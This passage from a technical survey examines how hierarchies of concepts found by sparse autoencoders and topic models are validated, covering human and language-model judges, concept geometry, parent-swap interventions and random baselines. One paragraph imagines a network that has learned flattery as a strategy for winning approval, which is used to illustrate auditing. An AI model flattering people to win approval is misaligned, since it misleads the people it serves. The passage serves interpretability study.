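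The human tasks also gave low scores to some topics that captured real patterns in the text. One topic included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", and another included "condolences", "mourns" and "board of directors". Only 23% of people found the intruder in either topic. But the topics correspond to property listings and death notices, which are common in the *New York Times*. Those patterns weren't obvious from a short list of words.

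Caitlin Doogan and Wray Buntine reached similar conclusions in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?* (2021). They found that a metric that predicts interpretability for one kind of text may not for another, and warned that measures designed for older models may not suit newer ones. They proposed judging topics by whether people can easily label them and agree on the labels.

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper reversal in specialist text. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, they fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and had philosophy students do the word intrusion task. BERTopic groups documents by their embeddings and then picks distinctive words for each group. It had the second-lowest $C_V$ scores (0.52 to 0.62) but the highest intrusion accuracy (0.900). Top2Vec also groups embeddings but picks the words closest to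 each group's centre. It had the highest $C_V$ scores (0.72 to 0.80) and the lowest accuracy (0.693).

The confidence intervals were wide, and the questions weren't equally hard for every model. An intruder is harder to spot if its meaning is close to the topic's, and BERTopic and Top2Vec probably had easier intruders than some of the other models. Correcting for this lowered BERTopic's score by about 1.4 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. The exact order of the models in the middle is uncertain, but $C_V$ was clearly unreliable for the models at the two extremes.

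Prouteau and colleagues also tried a new task in which people saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec, the worst model on word intrusion, was the best on this task. Human judgments therefore don't provide a single standard for checking a metric, so a researcher has to decide which judgment matters before collecting it.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can now give a language model the tasks designed for human judges, which makes the tasks nearly as cheap as a coherence metric. Girrbach and Akata used the language model Phi-4 to evaluate topics built from SAE latents. Phi-4 had to pick out one intruder from six words, so guessing would succeed 17% of the time. With 50 topics per topic model, it found the intruder 54% of the time for the SAE topics and 45% for the next best topic model, averaged over five text collections. With 500 topics, the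 figures were 40% and 32%.

These accuracies are much lower than the 70% to 80% that Hoyle and colleagues' crowdworkers averaged. Phi-4 scored 21% on D-VAE's topics, little better than guessing, though those crowdworkers had found them reasonably clear. The judge may not be responsible for this gap, because Girrbach and Akata also drew words from each topic's top 20 instead of its top 10, used different collections and trained D-VAE with their own settings. Either way, accuracy figures from different studies aren't comparable, even when the task has the same name.

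Their results on images also show that two tests of coherence can disagree. With 500 topics, Phi-4 rated the relatedness of words in one model's topics at 70 out of 100 on average, but found the intruder from another topic only 18% of the time. That model also had the least distinct topics. If all topics are about similar things, each one looks coherent, but an intruder from another topic also fits in.

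In some newer tests, the judge sees documents as well as words. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) has a language model read a document and pick which of two topic models describes it better, then turns many such choices into a ranking. The rankings agreed strongly with those from human judges. This test could credit the property-listings topic, since a judge who reads the listing can see why "taxes" belongs with "bedroom".

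Agreement between a language model and people is hard to measure. *ProxAnn* (2025) examined two topics on which people agreed with one another but the model's judgments differed from theirs. The rank correlations between the model's judgments and people's were moderate, at 0.48 and 0.58, but their judgments of how well documents fit the topic often differed only slightly. A rank correlation can be low because a judge has reordered several documents that fit almost equally well.

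The opposite mistake is to credit a language model with more than human ability. Many studies score a language-model judge by its agreement with the combined opinion of several people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that this score means little unless we know how well one more person would have agreed with the same group. It reanalysed three sets of judgments about software, such as the quality of code summaries, and compared each judge with a person left out of the group. The best judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline overall. GPT-4-turbo had appeared to have an advantage on summaries that people disagreed about, but a comparison using only humans produced the same apparent advantage.

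Those judges include an old model, and the tasks were about code rather than topics, so the results don't show how well current models judge topics. But the same method could easily be used to check a language model's ratings of a concept tree. Six people would rate a sample of the tree's links, and the model's ratings should predict the average of five people's ratings as well as the sixth person's do.

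### Asking people about parents and children

Word intrusion tests a single topic, but a hierarchy also specifies how topics are related. *Scalable and Robust Construction of Topical Hierarchies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2014) used a version of the intrusion test to check these relations. A judge saw a parent topic and four candidate children, each represented by its top five phrases. Three of the candidates were children of that parent in the tree, and the judge had to pick the one that wasn't or say that they couldn't choose.

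The researchers asked 160 of these questions about trees built from computer science paper titles and from news articles. They also asked 200 questions in which the intruder was a phrase from a sibling topic. Three judges with a computer science background answered the questions, and a tree got credit when the judges gave the same answer and their answer matched the tree.

The group's own method, STROD, splits a collection into broad topics, then splits each topic again. It was among the best on both tasks. On phrases, it did about as well as a simpler method that applies LDA repeatedly, which makes sense because the two use the same model within a single level. STROD did better at the false-child task, so its advantage seems to be in how it links parent and child topics. Coherence scores for the separate topics would probably not have shown this difference.

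But the test has an important weakness, which STROD's own model makes easy to see. In that model, a parent's word distribution is just a weighted average of its children's:

$$\phi_{\text{parent}}(w) = \sum_{z} \pi_z\, \phi_z(w)$$

where $\pi_z$ is the share of the parent that comes from child *z*. If a parent is 60% databases and 40% data mining, and "query" has a probability of 0.12 in the first and 0.02 in the second, its probability in the parent is 0.08. The parent's top phrases are therefore likely to include some of its children's top phrases, and a judge can find the false child by looking for the one that shares none.

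An arbitrary parent could pass in the same way. Suppose someone merged topics about databases, opera and gardening, and the parent's top phrases were "query processing", "soprano" and "rose bushes". Any judge offered those three children and one about football would reject football. But the parent would fail the phrase task, because its phrases have nothing in common. People therefore need to judge the parent on its own as well as its links to its children.

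The two tasks together can't show whether the parent is anything more than its children. Shi and Weninger (2018), in *Scalable Models for Computing Hierarchies in Information Networks*, distinguish two kinds of hierarchy. In a biological taxonomy, "primate" is only a grouping of species, whereas in a military chain of command, a general is a separate person who ranks above the captains. A dictionary's "animal" latent could match a separate component of the network or only average the components for particular animals. Judges who see the same top examples for both kinds of parent will give them the same score.

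For SAEs, the closest thing to the false-child test is a user study by Wittenmayer and colleagues, which Grandien and colleagues cite as one of the few attempts to evaluate a graph of latents. Most links got high ratings. The study covered 990 linked pairs and 110 random pairs, with five ratings planned for each pair. Participants saw three images per latent, with the relevant part of each image highlighted. After the researchers removed unreliable raters, 158 remained.

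Because the filter removed anyone who scored a random pair above 3 on the five-point scale, no random pair in the remaining data can have a score of 4 or 5. Most real links looked related to these raters, but we can't use the filtered ratings to estimate how often unrelated latents would look related too. We would need the ratings that the filter removed.

The random pairs were also probably easy to reject, since two latents drawn from thousands are usually unrelated. A harder comparison would use pairs from the same general subject that the graph doesn't link, such as a car's wheel and a road sign. If people rated those pairs nearly as highly as the linked ones, their ratings of the links would show only that the graph connects things from the same subject.

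GPT-5.5 judged the direction of the links and was told to count parts as children, so a tail could be a child of "dog". This rule is reasonable for describing images, but it means GPT-5.5's agreement with the graph doesn't show that the children are kinds of their parents.

### Scores that reward easy names

SAE researchers have an equivalent of a coherence metric. Usually, a language model reads inputs that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which other inputs activate the latent, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's score. This is close to Doogan and Buntine's standard for topics, because a latent scores well if it is easy to label and others can use the label.

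Both kinds of score reward groups that are easy to name, even when those are the wrong groups. The invented "bad weather" latent would get a perfect score, since the description "rain or wind" predicts exactly when it fires. A real feature could score badly if no short description fits it. For example, some of the dense latents in Gemma-2-2B track a token's position in its sentence, and a person or language model looking at the highlighted words might see no pattern. Common versions of these scores also fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

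The scores can also depend heavily on a group's strongest members. A person doing word intrusion sees only a few of a topic's most probable words, and Wittenmayer and colleagues' raters saw only the three images that activated each latent most. The "time" latent in the Tree SAE would look excellent in such a test, because raters wouldn't see its weak activations on party names, which led to a false link. Automatic scoring can avoid this problem by sampling inputs from the whole range of a latent's activity.

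For hierarchies, the most serious problem may be a bias against general concepts. Three of the studies point in this direction:

- Hoyle and colleagues found that NPMI favoured topics with unfamiliar words, which suggests narrower topics.
- In *ProxAnn*, the topics that people disagreed about tended to be too broad or to have several themes.
- Wittenmayer and colleagues' raters found rarely active latents slightly more consistent than frequently active ones, and the researchers suggest that this is because general concepts appear in more varied images.

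The last effect was small, and some broad topics are muddled. But a good parent latent has to cover varied cases, which makes it harder to recognise from a few examples. Choosing between dictionaries by average interpretability could therefore favour the one with fewer general latents, and so less of the structure that nested training is meant to preserve. It would be fairer to compare parents only with other latents that fire about as often.

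### When people may be the ones at fault

Human judgment is a reasonable standard for most topic models because their main purpose is to help people understand a collection. A topic that readers can't understand fails at that purpose, even if it describes a real pattern in the text. *ProxAnn* gives a sensible rule for interpreting disagreements: if people agree with one another but not with the topic model, the model is more likely to be wrong than the people are.

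This rule doesn't carry over to a dictionary trained on a network, because such a dictionary has to be accurate about the network rather than about its readers' concepts. When people agree that a group of latents makes no sense, the dictionary may have grouped them wrongly, or the network may itself group those things together. In the second case, the dictionary is right and people are wrong about how the network works.

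The "pool" group from CLIP is a likely example. Raters in a study like Wittenmayer and colleagues' would probably give it a low score. But if the group comes from CLIP's captions, deleting it would raise the tree's score and make the tree a worse description of CLIP. Grandien and colleagues note that their automatic metrics don't fully capture whether a hierarchy is meaningful to people, and they recommend combining the metrics with human inspection. Neither method tests how the network uses the concepts.

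This problem isn't entirely new. The property-listings topic described a real part of the newspaper, and most people failed to see it. But a reader who doubted that topic could open a few of the articles and find the listings. Nobody can check a latent against a network so directly, because the inputs that activate it show when it fires but not whether later layers treat those inputs alike.

Human ratings can still be useful evidence about a network, depending on how much more often people approve of real links than false ones. Suppose half the links in a tree match the network's own organisation, and people approve of 80% of those and 60% of the others. An approved link then has a 57% chance of being real, up from 50%, and a rejected link has a 33% chance. If the network's organisation is so strange that people approve of only 60% of the real links too, their ratings provide no evidence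 about which links are real.

Raters may well approve a high proportion of the false links in a tree trained on language, because parents that only summarise correlations in the text will often look sensible to people. Measuring that proportion requires a way to identify false links that doesn't rely on the ratings.

An auditor still has good reason to want a readable tree, since nobody can act on a latent they don't understand. But keeping only the links that make sense to raters would be risky. Suppose a network had learned to treat flattery and a certain style of formatting as parts of the same strategy for winning approval. Raters would probably call that link a mistake, and an auditor who removed it would lose one of the few signs that the network was behaving unexpectedly.

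## Whether the network computes with its general concepts

The case for nested dictionaries depends on the network having general concepts, which researchers can't test with the dictionary or people's ratings of it. They have gathered other evidence by measuring the vectors that language models assign to words, and by changing a model's activations to see how its predictions change. The evidence is fairly strong that general concepts appear in the geometry of the vectors, but more mixed on whether later layers use them.

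### A direction for "animal"

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of this geometry. It concerns the model's last step, in which each token $y$ in the vocabulary is scored as the next word by the dot product of its unembedding vector $g(y)$ with the final activation. Adding a vector $\ell$ to the activation therefore changes each token's score by $\ell \cdot g(y)$.

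In their definition, a vector represents "animal" if adding it makes animal words more likely but leaves everything else alone, including the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. If "dog" gained more than "eagle", the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, and every other word must have a dot product of zero. The group sets the vector's squared length equal to that shared value and proves that any vectors meeting these conditions satisfy

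$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0, \qquad \ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}) = 0$$

A parent concept's vector is perpendicular to the difference between any child's vector and its own, and to the difference between any two children's vectors. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) for "animal", (1, 1, 0) for "mammal" and (1, 0, 1) for "bird" satisfy both conditions.

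The proof doesn't show that a real model has such vectors, so Park and colleagues looked for them in Google's Gemma-2B. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They first whitened the unembeddings, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. They then estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The unseen members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the unseen members' average also fell to about 0. The angles between parents and children were close to 90 degrees, as predicted, and Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

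The group also added the difference between two parent vectors to the final activation. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the score of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the score of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. The second change varied across individual mammal–reptile pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to change the odds between two words by a factor of about three.

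This experiment adds little to the measurements of angles, although it looks like a causal test. No layers follow the final activation, so the change in score is just the dot product of the added vector with the unembeddings, whatever text the model was processing. The experiment can't show whether some later step uses "animal" to work out anything else.

### Whether the right angles mean anything

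*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same geometry appears where there is no hierarchy. The critics got similar pictures when they ran the original code on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, and on an untrained unembedding matrix. They note that two random directions in *n* dimensions are nearly perpendicular when *n* is large, with a cosine similarity typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes the vectors even closer to perpendicular.

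The critics' simplest example has six tokens, *a* to *f*, with perpendicular vectors of length one. They call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. They use the sum of the three members as the blegg vector. The first equation fails for the sum but holds for the average. With the average, the dot product of "blegg" with both "lant" and itself is 1/3, so the difference between "lant" and "blegg" is exactly perpendicular to "blegg", even though both categories are meaningless.

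High dimensions alone can't produce this result. If a parent and child had unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent vector and the difference (child minus parent) would be −0.71. The blegg example gives zero because the parent's average includes the child's token. The stronger objection is therefore that the estimates for parent and child share data, because WordNet's categories share words.

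In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described those added in a second version. Replacing each parent with a random category moved the cosines far from zero. Shuffling the unembeddings while keeping the overlap between categories left the cosines near zero, which supports the critics. But the group then drew a separate sample of 70% of the words for each category, so a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's words. The shuffled cosines moved to around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero.

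A short calculation shows why the last comparison is informative. Suppose the word vectors are perpendicular, each category's vector is a simple average, and the parent has *r* times as many words as the child. With separate 70% samples, the expected cosine is about

$$-\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{r - 0.4}}$$

which is −0.19 when *r* = 3. This is close to what the group found after shuffling. For the real vectors to stay near zero, the "animal" vector must have something in common even with animal words that weren't used to estimate it.

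The critics had also argued that "sadness" and "joy" should point in opposite directions but looked perpendicular in their plot. Park replied that the plot didn't include a vector for "joy". Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between the two emotions and 0.68 between "sadness" and the difference between the two vectors. The right angle between a parent and its child's difference from it therefore doesn't appear for just any pair of concepts.

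Using separate samples addresses the strongest objection to the parent–child result. Park and colleagues' other main finding, that sibling categories form the corners of a simple shape such as a triangle, is less secure because random categories also form such shapes. Both findings apply only to the final layer, since the whitening method doesn't work for the internal layers on which researchers usually train SAEs. Muchane and colleagues built this geometry into their hierarchical SAE, so the trees it finds in those internal layers aren't independent evidence for the geometry.

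### The same geometry from word counts

Even a real geometric hierarchy may be unrelated to how the model computes. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. They show that this pattern is enough to produce a hierarchical geometry in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it.

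The reason is easiest to see with four words: "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". Suppose each word has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its sibling and 0.2 with the other two. The principal components of these similarities are:

| Component | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | + | + | + | + | 1.9 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 1.1 |
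| Bird against fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flower against tree | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0.5 |

The broad division comes before the fine ones whenever siblings are more similar than cousins. Nava and Wyart prove a general version of this result for larger trees and confirm it in word2vec vectors for many parts of WordNet. Gemma-2B's unembeddings also match the predicted pattern much better than shuffled ones do. Parents and differences were also nearly perpendicular in vectors the researchers built from their co-occurrence formula alone.

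This supports the rival account of nested dictionaries. A linear nested loss recovers principal components in order, so it would find the broad divisions first even in word2vec vectors, which have no later layers that could use those divisions.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful for function but isn't driven by it. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that the geometry can arise without any function. A transformer might still learn to use directions that it first acquired from word statistics. Testing this requires evidence about what the model does with those directions.

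### Passing a property to a new member

People can use a general concept to extend a new fact about one thing to others of the same kind. Someone who learns that robins have a certain bone will expect sparrows to have it too, but will be less sure about whales. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) tested whether language models learn to do this from ordinary next-word prediction.

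They invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching. The training text never named the categories and only implied them through the properties that entities shared. All the names and properties were made-up words, so the models couldn't have learned about them elsewhere. They mixed these facts into the continued training of existing models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They also taught each model one extra property of a single entity, then measured how likely the model was to apply that property to the entity's closest sibling.

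The models extended the property to the sibling more readily than they extended the properties of more distant entities. This preference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. In a model with one billion parameters, grouping the entities by the similarity of their activations recovered the whole tree. The same method failed before training, so it doesn't simply impose the tree.

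This is good evidence that a network can acquire a hierarchy that affects both its activations and its behaviour. But the effect was weaker in larger models given the same data, perhaps because they memorised the separate facts more quickly. The experiment also does not show how the property spreads. The model may store a category and apply the property to its members, or two siblings may have such similar activations that a fact learned about one carries over to the other.

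In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to separate these explanations. They asked four models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. Half of their 4,032 pairs matched a category with a member, and the other half matched it with a similar or dissimilar non-member. Bees, for example, scored 0.92 for similarity to birds, and penguins 0.82. A model that relied only on similarity would therefore extend a property of birds to bees more readily than to penguins.

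For 79% to 90% of the pairs, the models gave the answer that category membership predicts, compared with 50% by chance. They usually answered yes for real members even when the similarity was low. But the probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, with a correlation of 0.26 to 0.42 for similarity measured from word use and 0.59 to 0.68 for similarity based on human judgments of objects.

To look for the cause, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which finds a part of the activations that changes the model's answer when copied from one input to another. The parts responsible for these answers reflected both category membership and similarity, and the researchers conclude that the two are entangled in the models. Because the model itself computed the copied values, this method tests whether the model uses them to answer.

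The result is compatible with a general "bird" concept. Suppose the "bird" component has strength 1 for robins and 0.7 for penguins, and a later layer uses it to determine which properties to extend. Category and similarity would then both affect the answer through a single direction. That concept would be graded, though, unlike Park and colleagues' ideal, in which every bird is equally a bird. The method also finds whatever part of the activations controls this kind of answer, which may not be a separate direction for each category.

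### Changing Tokyo's country

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied directions for particular parent concepts in the internal layers of four models. They covered five kinds of hierarchy: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each, they learned a linear map from a child's activation to its parent's activation in a later layer. Reversing this map gave a direction for a property such as "part of Japan".

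In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time. Subtracting the old parent's direction from the child's activations and adding a new parent's direction made the new parent more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length.

Directions that identified a parent concept did not always control the model's answer. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parent 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time. The model may have used other parts of the activations to name the parent.

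The researchers also tested whether editing one parent affected more distant ancestors. If they moved Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should place it in Western Europe and in Europe. If they moved it to China, the region and continent should stay the same. The table gives the success rates for places in Llama 3.1 8B.

| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
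| In another region of the same continent | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| On another continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

The rates for keeping an ancestor are weaker evidence than they seem, because an edit that does nothing also keeps it. A simpler method that rarely changed the country scored slightly higher on these rates. The changes the edits caused are better evidence that the model's answers follow the hierarchy.

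However, in the last row the continent changed about twice as often as the country. In many cases, then, the continent must have changed while the country did not, so the model can't simply have inferred the continent from the new country. More likely, the direction for "part of France" also contains a component for Europe, much as a child concept's vector contains its parent's in Park and colleagues' account.

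The experiment shows that editing a parent can produce fairly consistent answers about its ancestors. It doesn't isolate the general concept, because the edit probably changed the country and continent components together. A test of whether the model uses "Europe" would change that component without changing the one specific to France.

### Removing the parent from "Lily"

The same idea gives a direct test of a nested dictionary, which we can call the parent-swap test. The experimenter removes the parent latent's contribution from an activation, or replaces it with another parent's, while keeping the child's own contribution fixed. The experimenter then checks whether behaviour tied to the general concept changes for every child, including children that weren't used to find the parent.

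The dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained on a small model of children's stories is a convenient example because it has one latent for female names in general and others for "Lily" and "Sue". The general behaviour could be the model's preference for "she" over "he" later in the story. The experimenter would subtract the female-name latent's contribution wherever "Lily" appears and see whether that preference falls. The most important comparison would be the same test on a name such as "Beatrice", but only if the dictionary's training data contained no stories about Beatrice. The network itself should have seen the name in training, since otherwise it would have no basis for predicting "she".

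The table shows what each explanation predicts if every component has strength 1 and a direction perpendicular to the others, and the preference for "she" starts at 1. In the last two rows, the later layers add up the components for individual female names.

| Explanation | "She" after Lily | "She" after Beatrice | Lily's own component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names share a "female" direction, and later layers use it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
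| Names share a "female" direction, but later layers use only the individual names | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names share no direction, and the latent averages Lily, Mary and Sue | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The second row has the same structure as network B in the thought experiment about two networks that share a layer. The third row is the easiest to misread. Its invented parent points equally towards Lily, Mary and Sue, so removing it from Lily's activation leaves 2/3 of Lily, −1/3 of Mary and −1/3 of Sue. These add up to zero, so the preference for "she" disappears just as it would if the parent were real. Distinguishing the first explanation from the third therefore requires a less familiar name, such as Beatrice, on which the invented latent doesn't fire.

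If the dictionary's training data did include Beatrice, the invented latent would probably contain a little of her direction, and the effect would be small instead of zero. A general concept should affect rare and common names about equally, while an average should affect common names most. If the last column shows that removing the parent also makes the model worse at repeating Lily's name, the latent probably contains part of "Lily", and the experimenter hasn't kept the child fixed.

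Replacing the female latent with a male one would keep the activation more like those the network normally produces. But adding a latent is weaker evidence than removing one, because it tests only whether the output can be changed, not whether the output depended on something already present. Suppose the male latent is also only an average of a few common names. Even if the network had no general "male" direction, adding this latent after "Beatrice" would still make "he" more likely, because the later layers respond to those names.

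Errors in the dictionary can hide a real effect. If the Lily latent has absorbed part of the "female" direction, removing the parent latent leaves that part in place, and the model will still output "she". The experimenter should therefore also remove the parent's direction from the child latent. Chanin and colleagues did this for the "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B, but they tested only one child, in a flat dictionary.

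A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one, because the network may have copied Lily's gender to later words in the sentence before the layer where the experimenter intervenes. Testing several layers would reduce this problem.

### What exists for dictionaries

Nobody appears to have published this full test for a nested dictionary, though several methods have similar names or do part of it. Grandien and colleagues describe one by Luo and colleagues, which trains several SAEs and learns the links between them through structural constraints and perturbations of their latents. The perturbations help train the dictionary, and the evaluation relies on hierarchical consistency and how often latents fire together. On that description, the method doesn't measure what happens to the network's output, so it tests neither use nor editing.

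Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, change concepts at several levels and measure the effect on the output. They start with an image classifier trained to recognise labelled concepts, and use a hierarchical SAE to find narrower ones, such as "apple" and then "red apple". They then train a new classifier that makes its predictions from all these concepts. A person can correct a mistake at any level, and marking a narrower concept as present can also switch on its parent.

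These corrections often made the final classification more accurate, though some had no effect or made it worse. The new classifier has to use the concepts by design, so a successful correction doesn't show that the original classifier used the same hierarchy.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to testing use. It estimates how much each latent in the innermost group affects Gemma-2-2B's prediction of the next word. For latent *j* on one token, the score is

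$$\left|\, f_j(x)\; \big(\nabla_x L \cdot d_j\big) \right|$$

where *L* is the model's prediction loss and $d_j$ is the latent's direction, scaled to length one. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how quickly the loss would change if the activation moved slightly in each direction. A latent scores highly only if it is active and the later layers are sensitive to its direction.

The researchers kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total score, trained a new dictionary around them and repeated the process seven times. They ended with 197 latents that survived the last two rounds. Each round copied the chosen latents' encoder directions from the round before and froze them, so their survival is not independent evidence of stability.

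The selection is also biased against rare concepts. It ranks each latent by the 99th percentile of its scores across sampled tokens. Any latent active on fewer than 1% of those tokens gets a score of zero, however important it is when it fires. In ordinary text, a latent for female names could easily fall below that limit.

The score measures how much the network uses each latent on its own and doesn't test the links between parents and children. In the Lily example, if we replace the loss with the preference for "she", the parent would score 1 on "Lily" if the later layers used it and 0 if they used only the individual names. But the invented average would also score 1, because its activation on "Lily" is 0.58 and the preference changes by 1.73 for each unit along its direction, which multiply to about 1.

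Calculating the score separately for each child would make it much more useful. On "Beatrice", the real parent would still score 1, while the invented one would score 0 because it doesn't fire. Researchers could quickly calculate this for thousands of possible parents, then use the slower removal test on the ones that score well for unfamiliar children. They would still need that test because a gradient predicts only the effect of a small change, and removing a whole concept is a large change.

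## Controls and standards for validating a hierarchy

Scoring a dictionary takes less work than intervening on a network, so most SAE studies rely on automatic scores. A good score supports a hierarchy only if a dictionary without the right structure would have scored worse. Researchers have begun to check this by replacing parts of the dictionary, or the whole network, with random numbers.

### Dictionaries with random parts

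Korznikov and colleagues, whose tests on artificial data showed that a dictionary can reconstruct well while missing most features, also trained flat SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared each SAE with three baselines that training could only partly change:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction. Training can still choose which inputs activate it.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
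- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random projection of the activation. Training sets only its firing threshold and the direction it adds.

In the main comparison, the best baselines scored close to fully trained dictionaries on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score comes from the single-latent classification test. In causal editing, experimenters replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", which should change the model's answer about the city's country but not its answer about the city's language.

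The table gives results for one SAE design (BatchTopK) on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The headline probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which is poor at editing, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Across all the layers and designs tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Full training therefore helps, but often by only a few points.

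The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, and the encoder is unrestricted. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has almost no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature, which rules out a close match but not a partial one. Still, when they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows at most 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

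The editing score averages how often an edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One baseline on Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was no better than chance. The fully trained SAE scored only 0.527, so its edits seem to have done very little, and matching them on Llama was easy.

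Interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which both decoder baselines can learn. The frozen encoder can't learn this, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. A high interpretability score is therefore some evidence about when a latent fires but almost none about its direction.

This matters for trees because activation coverage also depends only on firing. Korznikov and colleagues didn't include nested SAEs in their tests on real activations, but it would be simple to train one with a frozen decoder and apply the usual linking rule. If the tree had about as many links as with a trained decoder, those links wouldn't be evidence that the network's vector for "corgi" contains its vector for "dog".

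Some tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used latents from Gemma-2-9B to find the same theorem in two proof assistants, or the same category in two databases. They gave more weight to latents that fire on few items, and scored each method by the average of one divided by the correct item's rank. For theorems in Lean and Metamath, the trained SAE scored 0.66 and a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity scored 0.15. For database categories, the scores were much closer, at 0.98 and 0.90, and matching the text alone scored 0.94. The random dictionary had no trained encoder, which made it easier to beat than one that did. But the result shows that researchers can use a random baseline to identify which tests are worth using.

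### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Another control trains the SAE as usual but randomises the network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied it to Pythia, a family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some random copies had no trained weights, while others kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network. In a further control, the researchers gave the trained network a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

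In the largest model, descriptions of latents predicted their activity about equally well for the trained network and the random copies. Only the control with inconsistent words fell close to chance. The random copies probably scored well because a random network still gives each token its own recognisable vector. A latent can then fire on one word, and the description "fires on this word" predicts its activity very well. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

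The trained network did differ from the random copies on one measure. Its latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies stayed tied to one token or a few. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found little similarity between latents from random and trained networks, and more between SAEs trained on the same trained model. Latents from trained and random networks can therefore differ a lot even when their average scores are alike.

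The two kinds of random copy are different controls for a concept tree. If a fully random network yields a link, the link must come from the text, the loss or the linking rule. For example, a latent for "the" might appear above another for "the" after "of". In a copy that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors already reflect which words occur together, so "dog" might appear above "corgi" even though the other layers are random. Comparing the trees from the two copies would show how much of the hierarchy comes from the embeddings alone.

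Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó applied a control of this kind to a geometric property of dictionaries. Their *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) starts from the fact that when *M* directions share a space of *n* dimensions, reading out one direction picks up some interference from the others. Each latent has a leverage $h_i$ between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the space it has to itself. Dividing the least average interference possible for a dictionary by the least possible for any dictionary of that size gives

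$$R = \frac{n}{M(M-n)}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{h_i} - M\right)$$

The ratio *R* measures how unevenly directions are crowded. Three directions spread evenly around a plane each have a leverage of 2/3, so *R* is 1. If two of the three are identical and the third is perpendicular to them, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and *R* rises to 4/3.

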